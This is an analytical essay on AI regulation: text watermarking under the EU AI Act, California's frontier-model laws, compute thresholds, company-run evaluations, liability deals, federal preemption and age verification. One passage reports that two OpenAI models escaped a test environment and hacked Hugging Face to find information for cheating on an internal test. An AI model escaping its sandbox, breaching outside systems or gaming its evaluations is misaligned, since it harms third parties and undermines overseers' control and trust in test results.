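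These were good reasons, and they still held two years later, when OpenAI decided to mark text anyway. On 5 October 2026 it announced a text watermark called textGrain. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes the move as a response to the AI Act. In OpenAI's own tests, replacing a quarter of the words in a 400-token passage with synonyms cut detection from 92% to 17%, according to ICTjournal's *Google et OpenAI renforcent le marquage des contenus générés par IA* (2026). The technology had not overcome the objections of 2024, so the legal duty is the best explanation for the change.

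A duty that covers every provider also removes much of the commercial risk of marking text. A company that marks its text when its rivals don't may lose users to them. If the law covers all the big chatbots, users gain little by switching. DuPont wanted an international treaty on CFCs for a similar reason, since a rule for American producers alone would have shifted sales to European ones.

Google's experience suggests that OpenAI's fear may have been exaggerated. Google was already marking text in its products in July 2025, more than a year before the EU required it, and its test on Gemini users found almost no effect on how they rated the quality of the answers. However, the test did not measure whether users would leave a chatbot whose writing a teacher might be able to detect.

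### Where the companies mark text

Anthropic announced text marking in August 2026. It made the change to comply with the EU's rules, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026), but it marks text from supported models worldwide. According to Anthropic, that includes text customers generate through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services.

OpenAI's plan is narrower. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that textGrain will roll out over several weeks to eligible EU users of ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. OpenAI said it was "not making text watermarking a global default at launch". Developers anywhere can turn the watermark on for some of the OpenAI models they build on, but it is off by default. In August, the Australian publication Information Age had expected both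 companies to mark text worldwide.

OpenAI plans to mark ChatGPT's text by default where the law requires it and not elsewhere. This comes close to the test that was missing from the history of Do Not Track, because the company, the product and the watermark are the same inside and outside the EU, and only the legal duty differs. Anthropic's choice shows that a European rule can also change what a company does in other countries, even though it can't require the change there.

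Readers in Europe will still come across unmarked ChatGPT text generated outside the EU. Students outside the EU who fear being caught using AI now have a reason to prefer ChatGPT to Claude or Gemini, so Anthropic and Google are taking some of the commercial risk that OpenAI reportedly feared in 2024.

The companies also decide who can check text. OpenAI accepts applications from researchers and expert organisations and reviews them case by case, citing the risk of false alarms and missed watermarks. Most of the public therefore cannot check text for the marks that the law now requires. OpenAI's detector shows whether it found an OpenAI watermark and does not identify the user.

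### Google's watermark spreads to its rivals

OpenAI adopted Google's SynthID for images in May 2026 and for audio in July. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) also names Apple as a partner. In October Google opened a SynthID detector for images, video and audio to the public, after previously offering the detector only to a small group of media professionals. ICTjournal reports that it recognises marks from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao, and should later recognise Apple's.

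One tool now covers several companies, which helps anyone checking a picture because they no longer need to guess which generator made it and find that generator's detector. But Google runs the service, sets its detection threshold and decides which partners' marks it reads. A company that dropped SynthID would lose recognition in that detector and in the checks built into Google's search engine, Chrome and the Gemini app, which together handle more than a million requests a day.

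Google's position is weaker than SawStop's was, because the code requires imperceptible watermarks but not SynthID. The companies that use SynthID chose it, and the C2PA standard for signed metadata is open to everyone. OpenAI runs its own public checking tool for its images and audio, so it does not depend on Google to confirm their origin. For text, Google has published a version of its watermarking source code, and OpenAI plans to release textGrain as open source.

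Google's position could still become stronger. The code calls for marking systems that work together, but it phases this in because, as Slaughter and May note, signed metadata is the only technique with a common standard so far. Until watermarks have a standard, the most widely adopted private system is likely to serve as one. Fábrega and colleagues warn that whoever runs a detector can return wrong answers, and they question whether anyone else would notice. This concern is greater when the operator competes with the companies whose content it checks.

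### The case for common standards

OpenAI set out the companies' argument in *Supporting Europe's work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026), saying that platforms strip metadata, watermarks degrade, and a label helps only where people see it. OpenAI therefore wants AI companies, device makers, news organisations and platforms to build shared methods that work across all their products. It supported the code's ambition but asked for enough flexibility to reflect the limits of current techniques.

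The first part of this argument is right. Platforms labelled only a third of AI-generated posts in Indicator's 2025 audit, and better watermarks alone would not have fixed that. The request for flexibility is harder to assess. No company could obey a rule that demanded perfect marking, but the companies that know most about what is feasible also gain when regulators set weak requirements. OpenAI's detection rates are useful evidence here because they are specific and unflattering.

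Google signed the code in July 2026 but criticised the wider trend. It warned that too many labels and legal disclosures could burden companies and make it harder for users to find clear information, according to 金融界's *谷歌7月24日签署欧盟AI生成内容透明度准则* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. Google would save money if there were fewer requirements, so the warning is self-interested. It is also plausible, since most people misunderstood the AdChoices icon and many struggle with AI labels. But the warning better supports having one well-tested label than having fewer duties. The code moves towards a single label by asking deployers to use a common EU icon or an equivalent.

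### Small companies and open models

Watermarking text adds almost nothing to the cost of generating it. InfoQ (2026) reports that Claude's watermark causes no delay and no change in price. The larger costs, such as building the marking system and running a detector, are fixed. Suppose a detector costs $200,000 a year. A company with a million users would pay 20 cents per user, and one with a billion would pay 0.02 cents. Similarly, Philip Morris could have spread the cost of FDA regulation over more cigarettes than its rivals could.

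Both sets of rules make some allowance for small companies. SB 942 exempts AI systems with a million monthly users or fewer. The EU's duty applies to providers of any size, but the code lets small signatories charge for detection if it is expensive to run. About half of the signatories are small or recently founded companies, according to CADE, which suggests that many find the code manageable. The figure doesn't show whether small companies that have not signed would find it manageable too.

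The rules could put developers of open models at a bigger disadvantage. The EU makes the company that offers a finished system responsible for marking its content. A small firm that builds its product on Claude gets text watermarks automatically, while one that builds on an open model has to add its own. Fábrega and colleagues know of no open-model watermark that is hard to remove. This makes closed models easier to build on, though nobody had to lobby for that result.

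The Apache Software Foundation's *EU AI Act and copyright* tells contributors to its open-source projects that Article 50 is the part of the Act most relevant to them, and classes those who build and distribute AI systems as providers. California's AB 853 puts pressure on websites that host open systems, which may remove systems whose developers cannot show that they comply.

### What 43 bills and laws left out

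Fábrega and colleagues searched legislative trackers and official websites by keyword for American and EU documents published between January 2022 and 3 January 2025. They kept 43 bills and laws from 18 US states, Congress and the EU, of which only seven had become law. They also kept six policy documents, such as guidance from the US standards agency. Two researchers sorted the contents into themes.

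Most of the 43 bills required nothing of AI companies. Twenty-six, including five of the seven that became law, put the duty to disclose on the people who used AI tools. Only 14 required AI companies to mark their output. Seventeen dealt with elections and political advertising, and ten called for official standards. Some bills did more than one of these things.

The 14 bills aimed at companies often required a mark on everything a system produced, which is not technically possible because some answers are too short to carry one.

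Only AB 3211 and SB 942 mentioned how anyone would detect a hidden mark. Read literally, the other bills would have allowed a mark that nobody could find. Ten documents said marks should be hard to remove, but none dealt with false alarms or forgery. Six of the ten called for marks as durable as technically feasible. Fábrega and colleagues object that the most durable visible mark would cover the whole picture, so lawmakers need to decide how much image quality to give up.

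Seven bills banned the removal of marks. Compressing an image can destroy a watermark, so such a ban could apply to ordinary users. It could also deter researchers who test watermarks by trying to break them.

Another conflict is between how much information a law requires and how much a watermark can hold. SB 942 requires the hidden disclosure to convey the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time and date, and a unique identifier. The 136 bits in the partner version of SynthID would hold 17 characters of plain text. The law lets the mark link to a web page with these details instead, but someone then has to keep that page online.

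The study ends before AB 853 and the EU code. The code fills some of the gaps, for instance by requiring detectors and setting requirements for reliability. Fábrega and colleagues also analysed the texts of the bills rather than the lobbying behind them, so their findings cannot show whether companies caused the gaps. But vague laws increase the influence of whoever writes the technical standards. AB 853 requires platforms to look for provenance data that follows an established standard, probably C2PA, whose steering committee includes Google and OpenAI.

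### Platform duties and liability for deepfakes

The 2023 commitments probably did not displace a federal marking law, because Congress was not close to passing one. President Biden followed the commitments with an executive order directing agencies to report on marking standards, and President Trump revoked the order in 2025. None of the ten federal bills in the study passed. Most of the failed bills, state and federal, expired when their legislative sessions ended. Louisiana's governor vetoed one partly over free speech concerns.

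There is more reason to think that marking AI content delayed duties for platforms. In 2024, AB 3211 would have imposed those duties. SB 942, which became law instead, did not, and AB 853 starts them only in 2027. The amendments that won OpenAI's support for AB 3211 do not explain the delay, since the bill failed even with that support. The EU code only encourages platforms to preserve provenance metadata and to offer the code's icon when people upload content.

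A separate law, the Digital Services Act, already requires very large platforms in the EU to reduce systemic risks. Slaughter and May read the code as implying that offering the icon may help platforms meet that duty, but doubt that it would protect them from enforcement over deepfakes. If regulators did accept the icon as sufficient, a cheap labelling feature would have prevented stronger measures, such as finding and removing harmful deepfakes.

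Liability is also unsettled. Under the code, providers are meant to make marks that withstand deliberate tampering and to forbid users from removing them. If someone removes the mark from a deepfake anyway and the deepfake spreads, Slaughter and May find it unclear whether the provider, the platform or the person who posted it is responsible under the Act.

American lawmakers did not treat marking as a substitute for stronger rules, at least for sexual deepfakes. In 2025 Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. It also requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, whether or not the images are marked.

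## Licences, safety tests and thresholds for the most capable AI models

Marking rules deal with what an AI model produces. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked a US Senate subcommittee to also control who may build the most powerful models. He proposed a new agency that would license development above a certain scale and could withdraw licences from companies that broke its safety standards. Models would have to pass tests for dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves onto other computers, and independent experts would audit the results.

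Critics said that licences would shut out OpenAI's competitors. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified beside Altman and also favoured an agency, warned that the burden could become too heavy for all but big companies. Altman told the senators that new rules should not hold back small companies, researchers or open models. Congress did not create the agency, and California became the main place where both the proposal and the criticism were tested.

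### What companies asked for in California

California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, hire auditors and be able to shut their models down. OpenAI opposed the bill and said that such rules belonged in federal law.

In July 2024 Anthropic offered to support the bill if legislators changed it. It wanted the state to hold companies responsible for catastrophes they caused, instead of policing their safety practices beforehand, and it opposed a new agency with power to write detailed rules. Legislators dropped the agency and narrowed the grounds on which the state could sue before any harm occurred. In August Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits now probably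 outweighed its costs. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) quotes Amodei's view that the "nascency" of AI testing "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it covered only large, expensive models and could give the public false confidence, since smaller models might be just as dangerous.

Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, tried again with a narrower bill, SB 53. *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* describes his July 2025 amendments, which applied the recommendations of an expert group that Newsom had convened. According to Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, legislators then weakened the bill by dropping safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied them.

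Anthropic endorsed SB 53, but OpenAI lobbied against it. In August 2025 OpenAI's head of global affairs proposed an alternative in a letter to Newsom. The letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), asked California to treat a company as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the code and was already working with the agency. Lehane argued that duplicate rules would help Chinese competitors, and that states could not run tests that require sensitive information and national security expertise. The last point is strong, but the proposal was a way to forestall state regulation. California would have accepted agreements it had not written in place of its own enforcement, and the company could negotiate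 one of them for itself.

Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025 without that provision. The law requires companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) explains in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. They generally have 15 days to report an incident in which unauthorised access or loss of control causes injury or damage, and 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

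### OpenAI changes its position

In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. They were reportedly looking for information that would let them cheat on an internal test. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), SB 53 did not cover the incident. In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had opposed a year earlier. It wanted the law to require monitoring of models for such behaviour during training and testing, and stricter cybersecurity.

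*OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (Reuters, 2026) reported that OpenAI called for mandatory national rules on 9 September. The company also endorsed four California bills. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), it says it reconsidered some of them "in light of the recent jump in capabilities we have seen".

| Bill | Subject | Who bears most of the duties |
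|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | Approving independent organisations to assess AI risks | The assessors |
| AB 1405 | Registration and independence of AI auditors | The auditors |
| SB 1119 | Protection of children who use companion chatbots | Chatbot companies |
| AB 1864 | Screening of orders for synthetic genes | Gene-synthesis companies and equipment makers |

All four bills had already passed the legislature when OpenAI endorsed them, so it could influence only the governor's signature. Three of them put most of their duties on parties other than OpenAI. The endorsements are therefore weak evidence of how much regulation OpenAI would accept for itself. The August request is stronger evidence, because OpenAI was asking for duties that would bind its own research. However, it had already begun strengthening its monitoring, at what it called "great cost and delays to frontier research", and a law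 would impose similar costs on its rivals.

The hack and the gain in capabilities are both plausible reasons for the change. The hack also gave OpenAI a reputation to repair, and the timing doesn't show which of these motives led to the change. Newsom has since signed SB 813 and AB 1405, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

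### What an exemption for small developers changes

Nair (2026), in *OpenAI Endorses California Safety Bills*, calls the strategy a "regulatory moat" and says that the national rules OpenAI wants would exempt start-ups and open models. The claim about start-ups is right, because Lehane wants the rules to cover only the "handful of well-resourced laboratories" with the most capable systems. On open models, he says only that safety policy should not become "open-weights policy by another name" and that most open models do not compete at the frontier (the level of the most capable models). An open model that reached the frontier could still fall under the rules.

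A real exemption for start-ups reverses the usual argument about raising rivals' costs, because the rule raises the leader's costs instead. A company that wanted to drive out start-ups would not ask for such a rule. In Puller's simplest market, with two equal firms, each earns 0.111 when neither has compliance costs. If a rule costs the leader 0.05 per unit and exempts the rival, the leader's profit falls to 0.090 and the rival's rises to 0.123.

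A weaker form of the charge still holds. A start-up loses the exemption once it grows, so it begins paying compliance costs just as it becomes a serious competitor. If compliance cost $20 million a year, that would be 4% of revenue for a company that had just reached $500 million, but 0.1% for one with $20 billion. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that OpenAI's proposals could protect established companies if they eventually applied to more developers, but that such protections may be needed.

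Developers of open frontier models cannot monitor a model that runs on someone else's computer or recall it after release. Duties that a closed service can meet with software could therefore amount to a ban on releasing these models openly. Whether that is a flaw in the rules depends on how dangerous the model is, which the safety tests are supposed to establish.

### Company-run evaluations

An evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one method in its *Technical Report*. Novices work through steps that simulate part of a biological attack, some with the model's help and some without, and the testers measure how much more often those with help succeed.

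The company that designs a study can influence the result without falsifying anything. Suppose 10% of novices succeed without the model and 30% succeed with it. A standard significance test would miss this difference in roughly two studies out of three with 20 people in each group, but in only about one in 20 with 100 people in each group. A small study is cheaper and more likely to be reassuring, so a rule that requires "an evaluation" without setting its size gives companies a reason to run a small one. The companies' choice of test conditions matters here much as it did with the tar machine.

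Large companies also gain because good studies are expensive and only they can run some of them. Outside reviewers depend on what a company lets them see. The research organisation METR reviewed Anthropic's account of the risks from AI that automates research and asked more than two dozen questions about it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"* notes that the account relied substantially on non-public evidence, including Anthropic's internal tests and monitoring. Readers of the review therefore have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they cannot check.

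Anthropic proposes to widen this access. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it publishes figures on how much of its research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it allocates computing power. It also plans to give embedded evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its own risk staff. This would address the secrecy, but Anthropic would still have chosen the measures and could end the arrangement unless a law required it to continue.

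### Published safety frameworks

A safety framework is a company's written plan for deciding when a model is too dangerous to develop or release without further protection. The company names dangerous capabilities in advance, such as helping a novice build a biological weapon, and says which safeguards it will add if a model acquires those capabilities. Several developers published such plans voluntarily before SB 53 made them compulsory.

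The law relies on the companies' expertise and then checks their work. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, defends this approach, arguing that acting too early may entrench bad rules and waiting may leave the public exposed, so the state first makes companies produce evidence. The people with the expertise to check that evidence often end up at the companies. Since working on the report, one of its thirteen authors has moved to Anthropic and one of its advisers to OpenAI.

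Companies that already had frameworks could comply cheaply, while later entrants have to hire the same staff and set up the same procedures. If the state can penalise a company for breaking its own promises, promising to stop training at a precise test score carries a legal risk, while promising "appropriate measures" carries almost none. Over time, this favours vague frameworks unless the state sets minimum requirements.

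California may now do so. In November 2026 a report that Newsom commissioned recommended that the state, rather than companies, set baseline standards. It also proposed independent testing throughout a model's development, power to order an emergency shutdown, and power to cap the use of AI to design its own successors. The legislature would have to enact these recommendations for them to take effect.

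### Does 10²⁶ still catch the leading models?

SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, such as additions or multiplications. A cluster of 25,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would take about 116 days to perform that many. A regulator can apply such a threshold before anyone has tested the model. Altman suggested a threshold of this kind in 2023 as the easiest option, though he preferred to define thresholds by capability and said the number of operations might have to be lowered as training methods improved.

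Training methods have improved faster than the law has changed. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, states in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10²⁶ operations. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), an Anthropic employee clarified that this figure includes the later stages of training, which SB 53 also counts toward its threshold.

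So the threshold no longer covers most new Claude models, though it may still cover the largest. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" allows for Anthropic's top models, Mythos and Fable, to have exceeded the threshold, and guesses that they did. Kaplan's statement is only about Claude, so it doesn't establish whether the same is true of OpenAI's or Google's models.

SB 53 covers a company once it has begun training a single model above the law's threshold. If Anthropic has done so, it must still publish a framework. But the law's duties concern frontier models, so a company can release a powerful model below the threshold without the safety report that a larger and possibly weaker model would need.

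A fixed threshold also favours efficient developers. If one company needs 0.8 × 10²⁶ operations to reach a given level of ability and another needs 2 × 10²⁶, only the second company's model legally counts as a frontier model, although the two are equally dangerous. Nesov guesses that improvements in 2026 cut the operations needed for a given ability by about a factor of three, for example from 3 × 10²⁶ to 10²⁶.

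Lowering the line creates the opposite problem. A federal bill that Anthropic drafted in 2026 set it at 10²⁵. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, said this would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). As computing becomes cheaper, more small companies will cross any fixed line, even as the leaders learn to stay under it. SB 53's revenue test protects the small companies, but it cannot cover leaders that train efficiently enough to stay under the line. The law requires the state's technology department to recommend updates to these definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027.

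OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Loss reflects gains from better methods as well as from more computing power. But Kaplan notes that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code, so a limit on loss alone would miss abilities gained at that stage. The regulator would also need companies to measure loss on the same text.

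### Do these tools steer regulators towards voluntary standards?

Yew and Judge argue that companies use protective technologies to shape the law. They distinguish tools that help a company avoid existing rules from tools that influence future ones. For example, a messaging company that encrypts conversations so that it cannot read them protects its users and also saves the cost of answering government demands for messages. Evaluations influence future rules. Companies present them as a young science, which makes the industry the technical authority and makes voluntary commitments look like the responsible choice for now.

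Companies' positions up to 2025 fit this account well. In 2023 OpenAI advised the US government to focus on developing "nascent" evaluation practices, and Amodei made the same point about SB 1047 a year later. In a 2025 letter, OpenAI went further and asked California to accept companies' voluntary agreements in place of the state's own requirements.

If tests are too unreliable for a law, they are also a poor basis for a company's own decision to release a model. This weakness in the argument from immaturity helps Yew and Judge's case. The best reply is that a company can change a bad test within weeks, which a legislature cannot do. This reply supports letting an expert agency revise the tests, but the amendments Anthropic sought in 2024 removed the agency that might have done so.

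Later events fit less well. SB 53 had already turned voluntary frameworks into a legal duty when OpenAI said in September 2026 that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments". Voluntary tools can lead to binding rules because they give legislators something practical to require. Their influence is clearer in the form of the law, which has companies write the plans and the state check them.

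Yew and Judge rely largely on how companies describe the tools, considered alongside the legal advantages. This evidence shows an opportunity and a motive, but it cannot show that regulators would have passed stricter rules without the evaluations. Yew and Judge do not claim that the tools fail to protect people or that companies act in bad faith.

### Oversight in exchange for protection from lawsuits

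Some proposals offer companies legal protection in return for accepting safeguards. In 2025 Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has since joined OpenAI, proposed that private bodies authorised by the government certify AI developers who opt in. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by their customers' misuse. An early version of SB 813 contained a similar bargain. The governor's office describes the signed law as a framework for independent verification and does not mention protection from liability.

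Whether exempting certified companies from liability improves safety depends on how likely victims would be to win in court without the exemption. Suppose an accident would cause $1 billion of harm. Basic precautions cost $1 million and leave a 3% chance of an accident, standard precautions cost $5 million and leave a 1% chance, and thorough precautions cost $12 million and leave a 0.2% chance. The company picks the option with the lowest total of precaution costs and expected damages. Certification requires standard precautions and removes all liability.

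| Chance that victims win | Precautions without the deal | Precautions with the deal |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Basic | Basic (the company declines) |
| 15% | Basic | Standard |
| 50% | Standard | Standard, but victims get nothing |
| 90% | Thorough | Standard |

The deal improves safety only when victims' chance of winning in court is between about 13% and 20%. Above that, the company would have taken standard precautions anyway, so victims give up their compensation with no gain in safety. Above about 88%, the deal makes accidents more likely. A stricter certificate would do better, but fewer companies would want it. Nobody knows how likely victims of AI accidents are to win, because courts have decided so few of these cases. A company that could not pay $1 billion would also fear a lawsuit less than the example assumes. If the certificate counted as evidence of care but did not end the case,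 companies would keep more of their incentive to prevent accidents.

### Federal preemption in December 2026

Companies also want national rules to replace some state ones. This is called federal preemption, and it would spare them from complying with many different statutes. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but his order cannot override a state law by itself.

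OpenAI now calls its policy "reverse federalism". In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026), the company presents similar laws in several states as the basis for a national standard. Its president, Greg Brockman, has also given a large sum to Leading the Future, a political fund that wants federal rules in place of differing state ones, according to the Korean news report *주별 AI 규제 반대하던 오픈AI "캘리포니아 AI 규제법 강화"⋯입장 바꾼 이유는?* (Kim, 2026). The two positions are compatible if Congress adopts the states' standards, but if it adopts weaker ones, the state laws will have helped bring about their own removal.

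Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked and was published by Politico in October 2026, shows what the exchange could look like. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the bill would have overridden some state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not those on child safety and civil rights. The federal government could have blocked a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court, and no other agency or official could have suspended it.

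Those damage thresholds resemble the ones in California's laws, but California uses them mainly to decide what companies must plan for and report. They are much harder to meet as a condition for stopping a model, because evidence that a disaster is imminent may come only after release. If the ban on other officials extends to the states, it would also rule out the shutdown power that California's report recommended in November.

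The draft would have let evaluators certify themselves and be paid by the companies they assessed, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. They would have had 72 hours to report an imminent risk. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Banning fees that depend on the result does not prevent this, because an evaluator who expects to be hired again has a reason to be lenient.

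Critics compared the draft unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that two House members had introduced in July. Anthropic said the draft's preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Its support for preemption is a change from 2025, when it backed SB 53 because it did not want to wait for Washington, though it had always preferred federal rules. By early December 2026 Congress had passed no law displacing the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

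### When weak rules on users reduce safety

At the 2023 hearing, IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI instead of the technology itself. That approach puts the duties on companies that adapt a general-purpose model, such as a firm that builds a medical chatbot, rather than on the company that made the model.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models how safety regulation can go wrong. A creator builds an AI model to some level of safety, then a specialist adapts it and can make it safer. They share the revenue, which rises with the final level of safety. A regulator may set a minimum safety level for either of them.

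In a simple case of the model, each company's profit is the final safety level minus the square of the safety it adds. Without a rule, each company adds 0.5, because adding any more would cost more than it earns. The final safety level is then 1, and each company makes a profit of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

If the regulator requires the specialist's product to reach 0.9, the creator can stop investing, because the specialist will have to reach that level alone. The creator then earns 0.90 with no costs. The specialist pays 0.81 to comply and keeps 0.09.

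| Rule | Creator adds | Final safety | Creator's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Specialist must reach 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Creator must reach 0.6, specialist 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

In this case, a minimum that applies only to the specialist lowers safety if it is between 0.75 and 1. Below 0.75, the creator would lose too much revenue by withdrawing, and above 1, the rule requires more safety than the market would have delivered. Minimums on both companies raise safety and both companies' profits, because each can rely on the other to invest.

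The example assumes the companies split revenue equally. In the full model, they bargain over the split after the regulator announces the rule, and Laufer and colleagues find that the effect persists across a wide range of settings. In one of their examples, with three specialists, regulating only the specialists reduced safety in two of the three fields, while regulating only the creator raised it slightly in all three.

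The model assumes that customers pay more for safety and that the regulator can measure it, and the paper includes no test on real companies. The model also leaves out catastrophic risks that no customer would pay to avoid. But it gives a regulator a reason to look closely when a maker of general-purpose models recommends light rules for its customers and none for itself. In the example with a minimum of 0.9, the creator's profit rises by a fifth, while the specialist pays for all the safety.

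## Age checks for apps and chatbots

In the last example, the maker of a general-purpose model gained from a rule that applied only to companies building on the model. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has sought a similar arrangement for age checks by asking lawmakers to require Apple and Google to check users' ages in their app stores. OpenAI instead proposed a California law that would apply to chatbot makers, including itself.

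### Five ways to establish age

The simplest method is to ask users their age. This costs nothing and collects little data, but a child can lie. An identity document is much harder to fake, but it ties a legal name to an account, a thief could reuse a stolen copy, and many children have no such document.

Face estimation doesn't require a name; the user records a video selfie, and software estimates their age. The gaming site Roblox, which admits children under 13, requires this of anyone who wants to chat with other players. Roblox says it deletes the videos after the check, according to Fortune (2026), but players can't verify that.

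A company can also predict age from behaviour. In January 2026 OpenAI began doing this in ChatGPT, using signals such as how long an account has existed and the times of day it is active. Accounts that seem to belong to minors get extra restrictions, and adults misclassified as minors can prove their age with a selfie. Most users don't have to do anything, but the company has to analyse everyone's behaviour to identify minors.

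Finally, a phone or app store can establish a person's age once and pass an age range to each app, so the app never receives a document or a birth date. But the store has to know the age of every customer, including adults who only want a weather app.

### Error rates in independent tests

The best independent figures are for software that estimates age from faces. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency, tests programs that developers submit. Its 2014 report found that the most accurate program was wrong by 4.3 years on average. Ten years later, the best program for ages 13 to 16 was wrong by 1.88 years on average. Biometric Update's *Yoti trumpets NIST age estimation results and testing plans* reports that this program, from the British company Yoti, correctly placed 57% of 13- to 16-year-olds in that age group. It also wrongly placed 8.3%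 of 8- to 12-year-olds in that group.

Matt Kaufman, Roblox's chief safety officer, says its system is accurate to within one or two years for people between about 5 and 25. That is close to NIST's best result, but an error of two years matters a lot near a legal age limit. If a program is wrong by 1.88 years on average and its errors follow a bell curve centred on the true age, the standard deviation is about 2.36 years. The results then depend on how old a person has to look to pass as an adult.

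| Estimated age needed to pass | 16-year-olds who pass | 20-year-olds stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 20% | 20% |
| 21 | 2% | 66% |
| 25 | under 0.01% | 98% |

A high age threshold keeps out nearly all minors but forces most young adults to show a document, which removes much of the privacy benefit of estimating age from faces. Real software also makes large errors more often than a bell curve predicts. In NIST's May 2025 results, the best program at a threshold of 25 still passed about 1.7% of minors, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*.

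Errors also vary between groups. Fortune reports that experts have doubts about the reliability of face estimation for women and some racial or ethnic groups. Biometric Update describes some progress, including one developer that cut its average error for East African men and women to below 3.5 years. NIST tests only software that examines faces, so these figures don't measure how often OpenAI's behavioural predictions are wrong.

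### Meta's campaign

In 2023 Meta hired the survey firm Morning Consult to ask parents about app downloads. Fortune (2023) reports that 79% wanted to approve their children's downloads, preferably in one place such as an app store. Apple and Google already offered parental approval, though not in the form Meta suggested. The survey measured convenience for parents, which counts in favour of Meta's proposal, but it could not show that children would be safer.

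Meta also worked less openly. According to Pixel Envy's *Lobbying Firms Funded by Apple and Meta Are Duelling on Age Verification*, three people familiar with the funding told Bloomberg that Meta was helping to pay for the Digital Childhood Alliance, a coalition of conservative groups. The alliance wrote the model for the App Store Accountability Act, which several states and members of Congress took up. Apple funded lobbying on the other side.

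In Yandle's story the bootleggers and Baptists never have to meet, but here the company with the commercial interest reportedly paid some of the campaigners' costs. That doesn't make the campaigners insincere. Concerned Women for America and the International Union of Police Associations were among the groups that wrote to a House subcommittee in support of the federal bill, according to a December 2025 hearing record (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025).

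### Utah, Texas and California

Utah passed the first app-store law in early 2025, and Texas followed that May. The Texas law, SB 2420, requires a store to verify each user's age and to get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app or buys anything through the store. App developers can ask the store for a user's age range. They must also, among other duties, rate their apps by age and tell the store about significant changes to their terms or privacy policies.

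Apple and Google prepared to comply with the Texas law by building new software interfaces to carry age signals, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Texas App Store Accountability Act ENJOINED*. Meanwhile, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group whose members include Apple, Google and Meta, sued to stop the law.

On 23 December 2025, nine days before Texas's app store age verification law was due to take effect, federal judge Robert Pitman blocked it. JURIST's *US federal court blocks Texas app store age verification law* (2025) reports that he thought it probably violated the First Amendment by restricting speech based on its content. Many companies then stopped preparing for the law, according to Morrison Foerster's *Texas App Store Law Takes Effect After Fifth Circuit Stays Preliminary Injunction* (2026).

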